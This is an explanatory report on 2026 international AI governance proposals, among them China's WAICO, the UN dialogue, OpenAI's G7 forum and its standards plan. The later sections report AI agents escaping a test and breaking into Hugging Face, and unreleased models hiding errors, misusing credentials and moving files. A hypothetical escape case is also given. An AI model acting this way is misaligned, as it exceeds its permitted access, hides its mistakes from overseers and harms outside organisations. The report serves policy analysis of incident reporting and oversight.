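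WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to the RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC brings together communications authorities from former Soviet states, six of which were founding members of WAICO. Harmonising standards means persuading countries to use the same ones, which does not require the power to impose them. Beijing has taken care to reassure members about this. Three days after the signing, Xinhua called WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation that would place no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development.

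Xinhua also listed three priorities for WAICO. The first is to build countries' capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage them to develop open-source software together. The third is to support the UN's work on AI. WAICO would thus share technology and information, much as the IAEA does through its technical assistance, and do some work on standards. It would not verify anything, so it would have no equivalent of the IAEA's safeguards.

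The agreement also covers decision-making and membership, but neither Xinhua nor the foreign ministry explains how members vote, who pays or how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. Xinhua says members will follow the principle of sovereign equality, which could mean either majority votes or consensus. Any member, including China, could block a decision if consensus were required. China could be outvoted under majority rule, but if it paid most of the bills as host, it would still have considerable influence, as the United States has in the IAEA.

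### Who has joined

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African founders, twelve Asian founders, and Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. China is presumably the 29th, since these add up to 28. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Including | Signed on 30–31 July |
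|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13, with China | Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10 | Kenya, Senegal, South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | 3 | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

These add up to 37, so one more country probably signed before the foreign ministry gave the figure of 38 in November. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 original founders as countries of the Global South, though Russia is not usually counted as one. A Chinese official privately told Chatham House that Beijing planned to expand the membership vastly, mostly by adding more countries from the Global South.

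India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders and that observers did not expect any to join. India also stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*. But Xinhua says that WAICO members remain free to cooperate with others, and some work closely with Washington. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya is a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes.

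The United States' absence from WAICO matters far more than any other country's. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the US had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If every country except the US joined WAICO, its members would have only about a quarter of that computing power. The members of a US-led body without China could have up to about 85%, but the body would leave out a country whose companies publish many of the leading open models.

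China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said China was the first country to ratify it and would work to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. On 15 November the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) still described WAICO as in preparation. By early December there was no sign that enough founders had ratified the agreement for it to take effect.

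### What China offers developing countries

Xi announced WAICO's creation the day after the signing. He promised to help countries in the Global South build capacity and to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI", according to Chatham House. Developing countries have their own reasons to want that help, because a country with few AI engineers and little computing power has reason to care more about getting AI than about limiting it. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

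Open models are the easiest part of the offer to deliver. If a health ministry adapts a Chinese open-weight model to a local language and runs it on its own servers, no foreign government can switch the model off, as Washington in effect did to Anthropic's models in June. Chinese commentary emphasises this contrast. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises it as a choice between a multilateral, open-source path centred on WAICO and an American one based on export controls.

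The ministry would still need chips to run the model and people to maintain it. China can give away a copy of a model for almost nothing and train people fairly cheaply, but computing power is harder to share because chips sent abroad are unavailable to its own companies. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, puts Chinese chips at a little over 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in the Chinese market in 2025. China therefore got more than half from foreign suppliers, and American controls limit what it can buy from them. At the Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation that covers computing, although Xinhua's account of WAICO's priorities includes no commitment to a particular amount.

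China also stands to gain. The Fudan researchers expect the software tools and cloud services behind Chinese models to spread along with the models. If WAICO matches countries that want AI with Chinese suppliers, it will do much the same job as the American AI export programme, except that countries join WAICO as members with some say in its decisions.

### Criticisms and Beijing's answers

European critics worry most about Chinese influence. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, published by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, one contributor says Beijing built WAICO to normalise an alternative to rights-based AI governance. The same contributor considers Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe, but calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. Another thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as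 a norm-setting body.

China's foreign ministry responds that WAICO works by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". WAICO has not published its voting rules, so outsiders cannot judge how much that means. But China may not need special voting rights, because it could gain influence through WAICO's practical work rather than through any declaration it adopts. If officials in a member country learn about AI from Chinese trainers and run Chinese models, they will probably write their technical rules to suit those models.

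WAICO also has little to do with the dangers of frontier models. Its stated aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but Xinhua's list of its priorities does not mention testing advanced models, reporting serious incidents or limiting what developers build. China's 2025 action plan does include safety, though, and Beijing is discussing the most dangerous systems with the United States. Holding those talks through WAICO would make little sense while Washington stays out of it.

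That leaves the other members without much protection. WAICO might encourage Indonesia or Kenya to adopt a Chinese model but have no independent way to tell them whether it was secure. If WAICO later tested models, it would be judging the products of its host and most powerful member. CAISI has a similar conflict of interest when it tests Chinese models.

Some think WAICO duplicates the United Nations' work. CGTN called it "complementary, not contradictory" in July 2025, a month before the UN created its own forum and scientific panel on AI. Whether WAICO complements these bodies depends largely on what they can do.

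### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 experts who assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss them. Xinhua reported that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for them to take a full part in shaping AI governance and for the process to respect sovereignty. China makes much the same arguments for WAICO.

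Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Tanner and colleagues summarise its first report, which warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear. The report estimates that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, their capacity would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the dialogue's first and second sessions.

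The chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. That may help governments as far apart as the United States and China accept the findings, but it means someone else has to decide what to do about them.

The dialogue's first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. All 193 UN member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. At a private meeting of policy experts later that month, several participants saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The dialogue has no power to inspect or regulate, and its mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel's mandate lasts three years.

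China presents WAICO as support for this work. Xinhua says the organisation will help carry out the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that led to the dialogue, and will explore cooperation with the UN. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech, he said that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. His presence at the signing gave WAICO some prestige, but it is independent of the UN, and only about a fifth of UN member states had signed up.

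For now, WAICO and the UN plausibly complement each other. The UN has a universal forum but no large programme to train officials or share models, which WAICO could provide. That may change after May 2027. If the General Assembly does not renew the dialogue and WAICO has a permanent Council and staff by then, many developing countries could end up discussing AI governance mainly in Shanghai.

### Would China join a US-led body?

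Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to Lehane's idea. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published twelve days after the briefing, does not discuss it either, but it covers American claims to lead at length. It interprets Bessent's plan to build American practices and values into AI models and spread them abroad as an ambition to shape global norms. The researchers would probably have similar doubts about Lehane's plan, because he also wanted the United States to use its lead in AI to create the new body.

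Their discussion of chips suggests that China would find it hardest to accept American authority over its technology. American rules from January 2026 require Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. Washington approved purchases by about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips when the researchers wrote. They argue that Beijing could see accepting the conditions as recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. An international body that had CAISI test Chinese models before release would raise the same objection, this time over China's own products rather than American chips.

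China does not insist on doing everything through the UN, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese experts abroad, as a sign that Beijing is willing to discuss frontier AI elsewhere. China also belongs to the IAEA, which the United States proposed and does not control. It could plausibly join another organisation on those terms, with Washington convening the talks and both countries helping to write the rules. It would probably also insist that foreign testers get the same access to American models as to Chinese ones.

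China can already promote its views to developing countries through WAICO, so it has less to lose by refusing an American offer and can ask for better terms. But WAICO cannot ease Beijing's fear of secret American hacking tools. A US-led body might, if it gave China early warning of new capabilities or the kind of defensive access that Paul Triolo suggested. Beijing would probably value either of these more than a seat in the body.

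Both governments could start with something smaller. Kenya, which belongs to both WAICO and the institutes' network, could propose that WAICO use the network's testing methods when members choose a model. WAICO's Council could also invite outside testers as observers if its rules allow. Chinese and American experts would then use some of the same tests without either country joining the other's organisation.

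## The forum proposed to the G7 in June and July 2026

Five weeks after Lehane suggested an AI body that included China, Altman took a similar idea to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. On 1 July he described it in the Financial Times as a US-led forum that would give countries access to advanced AI if they followed its rules. Lehane had called it a forum for democratic countries, but Altman's article does not limit it to democracies or mention China. The G7 leaders discussed the idea but did not include it in their statement that covered frontier AI.

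### The lunch at Évian

The G7 leaders met in the French resort of Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June 2026 and devoted a working lunch on the last day to AI. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined them. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the organisers also invited the heads of smaller labs, such as France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI. Trump brought Bessent, Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part as guests.

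Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models five days earlier, and the other governments wanted to know whether they could rely on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". The leaders also discussed a narrower remedy, a list of "trusted partners" that could keep using restricted American models to strengthen their cyber defences. These partners might be countries or companies, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

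The lunch was private, and reports differ on what each executive asked for. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, cites two anonymous sources who told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis wanted a US-led coalition to shape international rules. Constantin separately reports that Altman called for an international testing forum. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that all three asked for the coalition. The disagreement may not matter much, since both versions involve common standards for the most advanced models.

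Lehane told reporters afterwards that the countries and companies had been "coalescing" around a forum for "the different democratic countries" to work on standards. He hoped the standards would help preserve access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). An OpenAI official said Carney had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which had an interest in reporting agreement.

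### What the leaders put in writing

Macron (2026), the summit's host, partly confirmed OpenAI's account in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*. He said the participants had agreed to build "a platform for discussion and cooperation between a number of democracies" that would set common standards and share information on security, and that ministers would finalise the work in September. He wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes, which sounds like a reason to exclude China. He doesn't say in the published excerpt that the United States would lead the platform.

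The leaders were more cautious in their written commitments. They adopted nine statements, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, and none has AI in its title. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks, and ask an existing group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The paragraph does not mention a forum, common safety tests or a right of access to models.

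*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, but the growth statement does not contain those words. Even if the leaders did agree to them, common methods of assessment would be much less than the organisation Altman wanted.

In June the leaders asked existing groups to study the problem, and Macron promised something bigger on their behalf. The promise had some effect. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to other countries about setting up a safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). But when the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, the chair's statement listed a dedicated high-level group only as an option, according to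 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). The statement gave preference to using work already under way, including that of the institutes' network.

### Altman's article

Altman's article came out two weeks after the lunch. Its central proposal, quoted by SiliconANGLE, is a forum that would set accepted standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" and supply the technology to those who take part and follow the rules. Its members could include government representatives, independent technical experts and others.

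The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published an Arabic translation, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (2026), which gives more detail on membership. A country would join by committing to the forum's rules. Companies in that country would undergo regular audits and certification in return for dependable access to advanced systems.

This plan was fuller than Lehane's in May because it outlined verification, through audits, and technology sharing, with access to the models as the reward.

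However, the audits seem aimed mainly at customers. A company that needs a certificate to get access to an advanced system is presumably a bank or a hospital group rather than OpenAI. Altman did write that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely, but he didn't explain how. The article sets no threshold for which models the forum would cover, and it doesn't specify voting rules or any power to stop a release.

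Altman also wrote that without global standards, the only option left would be strict restrictions, perhaps imposed by each country on its own. This warning described OpenAI's own situation fairly well after the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. A forum with published rules would make it easier for the company to sell its models abroad.

### What a country would gain by joining

The value of access to the best American models depends on how much more they can do for a country than the best model it can run without American permission. The eight-month lag that CAISI found in DeepSeek's model hardly matters to a school that wants help with translation, but it could matter a great deal to an electricity company, because attackers with a newer model may find flaws in the company's software that its own model misses.

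Suppose a country values a year's access to the best American models at 13, and a year with its best alternative at 10, in any units it likes. Following the forum's rules costs it 1:

gain from joining = 13 − 1 − 10 = 2

The country should join if it can count on the access. But suppose Washington might cut it off anyway, as it did to Anthropic's foreign users in June. The country would fall back on its alternative, and the disruption would cost it 5, leaving a year worth 5. If *q* is the chance of being cut off in this way:

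gain from joining = 13(1 − *q*) + 5*q* − 1 − 10 = 2 − 8*q*

With these invented numbers, a one-in-four chance of losing access wipes out the gain. The promise of access would therefore have to bind the US government as well as the companies, because the Commerce Department can withhold OpenAI's models even if Altman offers them. The forum could limit the risk by requiring notice and a stated breach before anyone lost access, but Washington would then have to give up some of the freedom it used in June.

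A member that leaves could lose more than a country that never joined. If its tax office has built software around an American model, the office must rebuild the software and retrain its staff. The incentive to stay therefore grows over time, which helps enforce the rules but also gives governments a good reason to hesitate before joining. Chan quotes Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, who says such countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access. Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, even though Carney reportedly liked the idea of a forum.

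The incentive of access to models is weakest for the countries and companies that matter most for frontier safety. The United States already has the models. China has its own, and American companies already deny it their best ones, so the forum could offer China access but could not threaten to withdraw it. A frontier lab that broke the rules would not much mind losing access to its competitors' models.

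Members could discipline the labs by agreeing to buy only from certified ones. This would reverse the incentive by making access to customers the reward. The labs would have something to lose, since most users of the leading American platforms live abroad. Trager and colleagues built their 2023 proposal on a similar threat to refuse trade. Altman's article does not go that far, and Washington seems unlikely to agree to let other countries shut out an American company.

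### Could China join?

In May Lehane said that countries including China could "potentially participate". In June he spoke of democratic countries, and on 15 July he wrote that the United States should turn its national standard into a global approach "built on democratic values". OpenAI stopped mentioning the invitation to China but did not announce that it had dropped it.

Altman's article can be read as allowing China to join. Any country that follows the rules could be a member, whatever its political system. He writes that every country deserves access and that the whole world has to ensure compliance with the standards, since misuse by anyone could do serious harm. A body without China would leave out some of the most capable developers. He also points out that governments created the IAEA early in the Cold War, and the Soviet Union was one of its founders, which makes it an odd precedent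 for a body limited to allies.

There is also a good case for reading the article as a plan for democracies. Altman wants the United States to lead and thinks the countries at the G7 could be the starting point. Those countries would have written the rules before China could apply. He also insists that democratic institutions must not hand their responsibilities to AI labs, though that passage is about governments and companies and does not say which governments may join.

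The text is ambiguous, but OpenAI's other statements that summer favour the second reading, at least for the forum's early years. In June, OpenAI asked Washington for stronger export controls. It could not easily have also promised China advanced technology in return for good behaviour, unless it expected the controls to loosen later.

The audience may explain much of the difference. In May Lehane was answering a reporter's question about a summit in Beijing, and in June he was speaking at a meeting of American allies. But the G7 was willing to talk to China about some subjects. On 11 June, six days before the lunch, its members and guests held a videoconference with China on trade imbalances and growth, which Macron said was the first of its kind in more than 20 years. He wanted China "at the table" for that subject but proposed a platform of democracies for AI.

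"Democratic" was also a loose description of the countries present. Macron described the guests as democracies, but they included Egypt. Its president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who sat beside Altman, with Trump on Altman's other side, came to power after leading a military coup in 2013. If Egypt can take part, the word describes the countries the United States and its allies are willing to work with more than it sets a rule for membership. Bitter notes that without China, a framework's claim to universal legitimacy is in doubt.

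### Aviation and banking as models

Altman named aviation safety and international financial rules as precedents, alongside the IAEA. The main international body for aviation is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Carney reportedly suggested the Financial Stability Board (FSB) as a precedent. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, added two more in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026): the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets rules for banks, such as how much capital they must hold to absorb losses.

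| Body | Founded | Members | China | If a country falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 1947 | 193 countries | Member | ICAO publishes audit results; other countries can refuse its airlines |
| Basel Committee | 1974 | Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Since 2009 | Reviewers publish the gaps; national regulators decide what to do |
| FATF | 1989 | About 40, with over 200 jurisdictions committed to its rules | Since 2007 | FATF puts it on a public list; banks and governments treat it as risky |
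| FSB | 2009 | 24 countries and territories, the EU and international bodies | Since 2009 | Other members review it and apply pressure |

All four include China. Two began without it, which gives some support to starting with the G7 and widening later. But FATF took 18 years to admit China, and the Basel Committee took about 35. Altman expected systems with astonishing abilities within a year or two, so a similar delay would leave China outside for the whole period that worried him.

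None of these bodies can force a country to do anything. They write standards, check who follows them and rely on governments and businesses to act on the results. ICAO, for example, checks whether governments supervise their airlines properly. If one does not, the United States or the European Union may restrict its airlines' flights. This works because countries can refuse to let foreign planes land.

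FATF is the closest to Altman's plan, because a country that breaks the rules loses access to something valuable. When FATF blacklists a country, foreign banks become reluctant to handle its payments, and the country has few ways of doing without them. A government that lost access to American AI would not be cut off in the same way, because it could download a Chinese model the same day, though a weaker one.

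The FSB would be by far the easiest to copy. Its members make no legally binding commitments, which would suit an American administration that rejects global governance. But the FSB can rely on national regulators that already have strong powers over banks. Few countries have regulators with comparable powers over frontier labs, and the US government's own tests are officially voluntary, so an AI version would have less to coordinate.

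An AI forum could also adopt aviation's approach to accident investigation early. Under ICAO's rules, countries investigate serious accidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame or liability, and publish what they learn. AI companies might report failures more honestly under the same arrangement, and countries could start it without agreeing on who may use which model.

### Wheeler's two conditions

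Wheeler thought the G7 should accept the companies' offer, but that governments and civil society should help write the standards and the results should be enforceable. He saw a commercial motive in the proposal, since companies want to sell the same product everywhere and different national rules make that expensive. He considered this concern legitimate but did not want it to decide what the standards covered.

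Wheeler argued that the companies would prefer to keep to technical questions because governments could then appear to act while the companies' conduct stayed the same. He also wanted rules on their behaviour. For example, a company that controls models and computing power might have to let independent developers connect to its systems and might face audits of how it treats them.

These are mostly competition rules. They might be good policy, but they would make the forum harder to set up, because governments that agree on how to test a model for hacking could still disagree about how to treat a dominant company. His point about participation applies to safety too. People who use AI or are harmed by its failures have reason to want stricter tests than the companies being tested do. Altman's list of members ends with "others", which could include civil society but doesn't guarantee it a place.

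On enforcement, Wheeler noted that countries that ignore FATF risk being blacklisted and that national regulators enforce Basel III, a set of tougher bank rules. The Basel Committee agreed on those rules in 2010. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries larger than the G7, had set up the committee in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed. Wheeler mistakenly wrote that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis.

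The correct date changes the lesson because the committee was already more than three decades old when the crisis came. It had written two sets of capital rules by then, so it could produce a third in about two years, while the first had taken 14. Governments that wait for an AI disaster before founding a forum should expect the slower pace at first. The committee's rules also have no legal force until each country adopts them, so the enforceable standards Wheeler demands would require national laws.

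### Amodei's regulator and Hassabis's standards body

Amodei has argued for rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which SiliconANGLE describes as more prescriptive than Altman's forum. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the FAA can later ground the aircraft. Under similar rules for AI, a developer would need approval to release a model, and a regulator could later take it off the market. OpenAI's June blueprint would not let CAISI block a release.

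The FAA let Boeing do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. Although both countries belonged to the same international system, China did not have to wait for an American decision, and that helped. If all members of an AI forum accepted a certificate issued by one country, they would need a similar freedom to act on their own doubts.

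Hassabis wanted the industry to do more of the regulating itself. At the lunch he called for a US-led standards body that would ideally work closely with "the international democratic community", and he published a paper in mid-July. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes his proposal as a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

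FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation funded by its member firms. It writes rules, examines the firms and can fine brokers or expel them from the business. An AI body on this model could pay salaries that would attract people from the labs, and it could change its tests without waiting for Congress. That would solve two of CAISI's biggest problems. The danger is that companies would write rules to suit themselves, particularly since there are so few frontier labs and a body that offended one could lose much of its income.

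US law deals with this danger in finance by requiring nearly all brokers who serve the public to join FINRA, and by letting a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reject FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties. Without similar laws for AI, a lab that disliked a ruling could leave the body. Even with such laws, a French or Chinese lab would have to follow the body's rules only if its own government required it to or if it wanted to sell in the United States.

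## The standards proposal of September 2026 and what followed

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier AI. This plan was more modest than the forum Altman had described in July, because nobody would have to follow the standards unless a government adopted them. Altman then argued for standards at the UN Security Council, where he had to account for a recent incident in which OpenAI's own agents had hacked another company. Ten weeks after the September proposal, he and Greg Brockman made a much stricter one, that the labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become.

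### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI later called the incident a preview of the dangers of recursive self-improvement (RSI), though not a direct result of it. Most government testing, including under the American system that Trump set up in June, happens shortly before a model's release. That can be too late to prevent this kind of accident, which happens while the developer is still testing the model.

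On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposed a legal duty that fits the case closely. It would require a developer to give affected parties prompt written notice if its model, during development or testing, got past another organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The duty is narrow, since the public might not find out and an agent that broke in but touched nothing important might not count. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

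A week later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on its models' behaviour over the previous six months. Lehane defines misalignment as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, whether or not it is conscious or malicious. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) says that unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. The scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI chooses what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell whether there were more than six incidents.

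### What the standards would cover

Under OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, CAISI and national industry bodies would organise the work, building on AI safety institutes abroad. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the institutes' countries as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The list nearly matches the membership of the institutes' network, but it adds Germany and India and leaves out the European Union. India would be a valuable addition because it has very many AI users and has stayed out of WAICO. The EU is an odd omission because it already has rules for AI models, and companies would want the new standards and those rules to match.

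OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory pre-release review, or approval requirements", according to Yildirim's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026). National governments would decide whether to write them into law. As in July, the company cited aviation and financial stability as models.

That makes the plan much easier for Washington to accept than a body like the IAEA. It is also less demanding than the compulsory testing by CAISI that OpenAI supports in the US. The two positions are compatible, since only national governments can enforce rules on companies. But two countries could run the same test and set different pass marks, or one of them could ignore the result.

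The first subject for the standards is progress towards RSI, including how much research AI does on its own inside a company. OpenAI already had a figure for this. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. On that count AI does three-quarters of the work, but research may not go four times as fast. Imagine a ten-day project in which the researchers spend half the time waiting for training runs to finish. If agents make the other half four times faster, the project takes:

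5 + 5 ÷ 4 = 6.25 days

The research is then only 1.6 times as fast. One lab could report the share of work that AI does and another the change in speed. Both figures could be accurate but give very different impressions of how close the labs were to RSI. A common standard would have to specify which figure to report and how to count an agent's working day.

The second subject is human oversight. OpenAI wants to agree on which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review, because people could otherwise lose control of research they no longer understand. Triggers are necessary because, by OpenAI's own figure, each researcher would have three days' worth of work to read every day if they had to check everything the agents did. A sensible trigger might be an agent trying to change the software that monitors it. But developers would have to think of the dangerous cases in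 advance, which is hard when the research is new.

The third subject is incidents, which OpenAI wants common ways to classify, track and report, with shared severity levels. An OpenAI official told Curi that the standards should cover incidents both in testing before deployment and in the real world (*OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, 2026).

### A hypothetical incident

An example shows what governments and companies would have to settle. An American lab is testing an unreleased agent on an accounting task when the agent gets out of the test environment and copies customer records from an insurance company in Kenya. The severity scale below is invented, but level 3 is based on the notice Lehane wants developers to give.

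| Level | What has happened | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model breaks a rule inside the test environment | The lab's safety staff |
| 2 | It gets out but does not materially affect anyone else's systems | The national institute as well |
| 3 | It reads, alters or destroys something in another organisation's systems | The victim and the institute in its country as well |
| 4 | The harm is spreading or threatens essential services | Other governments and infrastructure operators as well |

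In the morning, the lab's monitoring software alerts staff that the agent has reached the internet. They stop the test and report a level 2 incident to CAISI. By the afternoon they have found the insurer's records in the logs, so they raise the incident to level 3 and write to the insurer, which fixes the vulnerability and warns its customers. CAISI alerts the Kenyan institute, which can ask whether the agent reached anyone else in the country. The lab then investigates why the agent did this and shares its findings so that other labs can check their own models.

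Even this simple case does not fit neatly into the official's two categories, because the incident began in a test and harmed a real company. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify for the same reason. The standards would need to require separate records of where the model was running and whom it affected.

The lab would also have a reason to leave the incident at level 2. It could argue that nobody had proved the agent read the records, or that the access was not "material". One remedy would be to use the higher level until the logs rule it out. Labs would then send some unnecessary warnings, but victims would hear about incidents sooner.

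CAISI would have no partner on OpenAI's list to call if the insurer were in Brazil. A warning about an insurer in China would have to go through the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create later that week.

Once labs report incidents in the same way, people will compare them, and the comparison could easily mislead:

reported rate = true rate × share of incidents detected

A lab with 2 incidents per million tasks that detects 90% of them will report 1.8 per million. A careless lab with 10 per million that detects only 10% will report 1, and will look almost twice as safe although its true rate is five times higher. The standards therefore have to cover how labs look for incidents as well as how they report them. Lehane seems to recognise this, since he calls monitoring the most urgent place to start. He says OpenAI monitored everything its Astra model did, including its written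 reasoning.

### China and the case for American leadership

OpenAI argued that the United States should lead because its companies are at the technical frontier and it has a privileged position in finance, trade, defence and information systems. It added that countries will also compete to get others to adopt their AI, and that whoever drives "realistic cooperation and sensible rules of the road" may have the advantage. Yildirim takes this to mean that leading on standards would help the United States beat China, an argument likely to appeal to Washington.

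OpenAI's list includes no Chinese institute, and neither Yildirim nor Constantin reports any invitation to China. However, the day after the proposal came out, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China on AI and called communication between them a "starting place", according to Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*.

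OpenAI therefore seems to have separated two tasks that Lehane combined in May. Friendly institutes would write the standards, and the US and Chinese governments would discuss emergencies. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) likewise describes the proposal as a call for an American-led coalition, made while Washington was tentatively approaching China about a hotline.

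The separation may not last, because the two governments also need a definition of a serious incident. Curi expects industry recommendations to heavily influence the American approach to China. If Washington used OpenAI's severity levels in the talks, China would be discussing standards written by a group it had not joined. It would probably want to rewrite them, which would be easier before ten other countries had put them into law.

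Countries other than China might also object. Yildirim doubts that other governments would accept American leadership when Trump's approach to trade has alienated long-standing allies. OpenAI says the standards should not favour any country, but a US Commerce Department office whose job includes promoting American companies would run the process.

### The Security Council and the call by 20 countries

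On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for governments to keep the most advanced models under human control. According to Stubb's office in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries backed the appeal, including Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the text published by Stubb's office, says AI can improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies, but that frontier models pose serious risks "if not appropriately managed". It refers to recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in.

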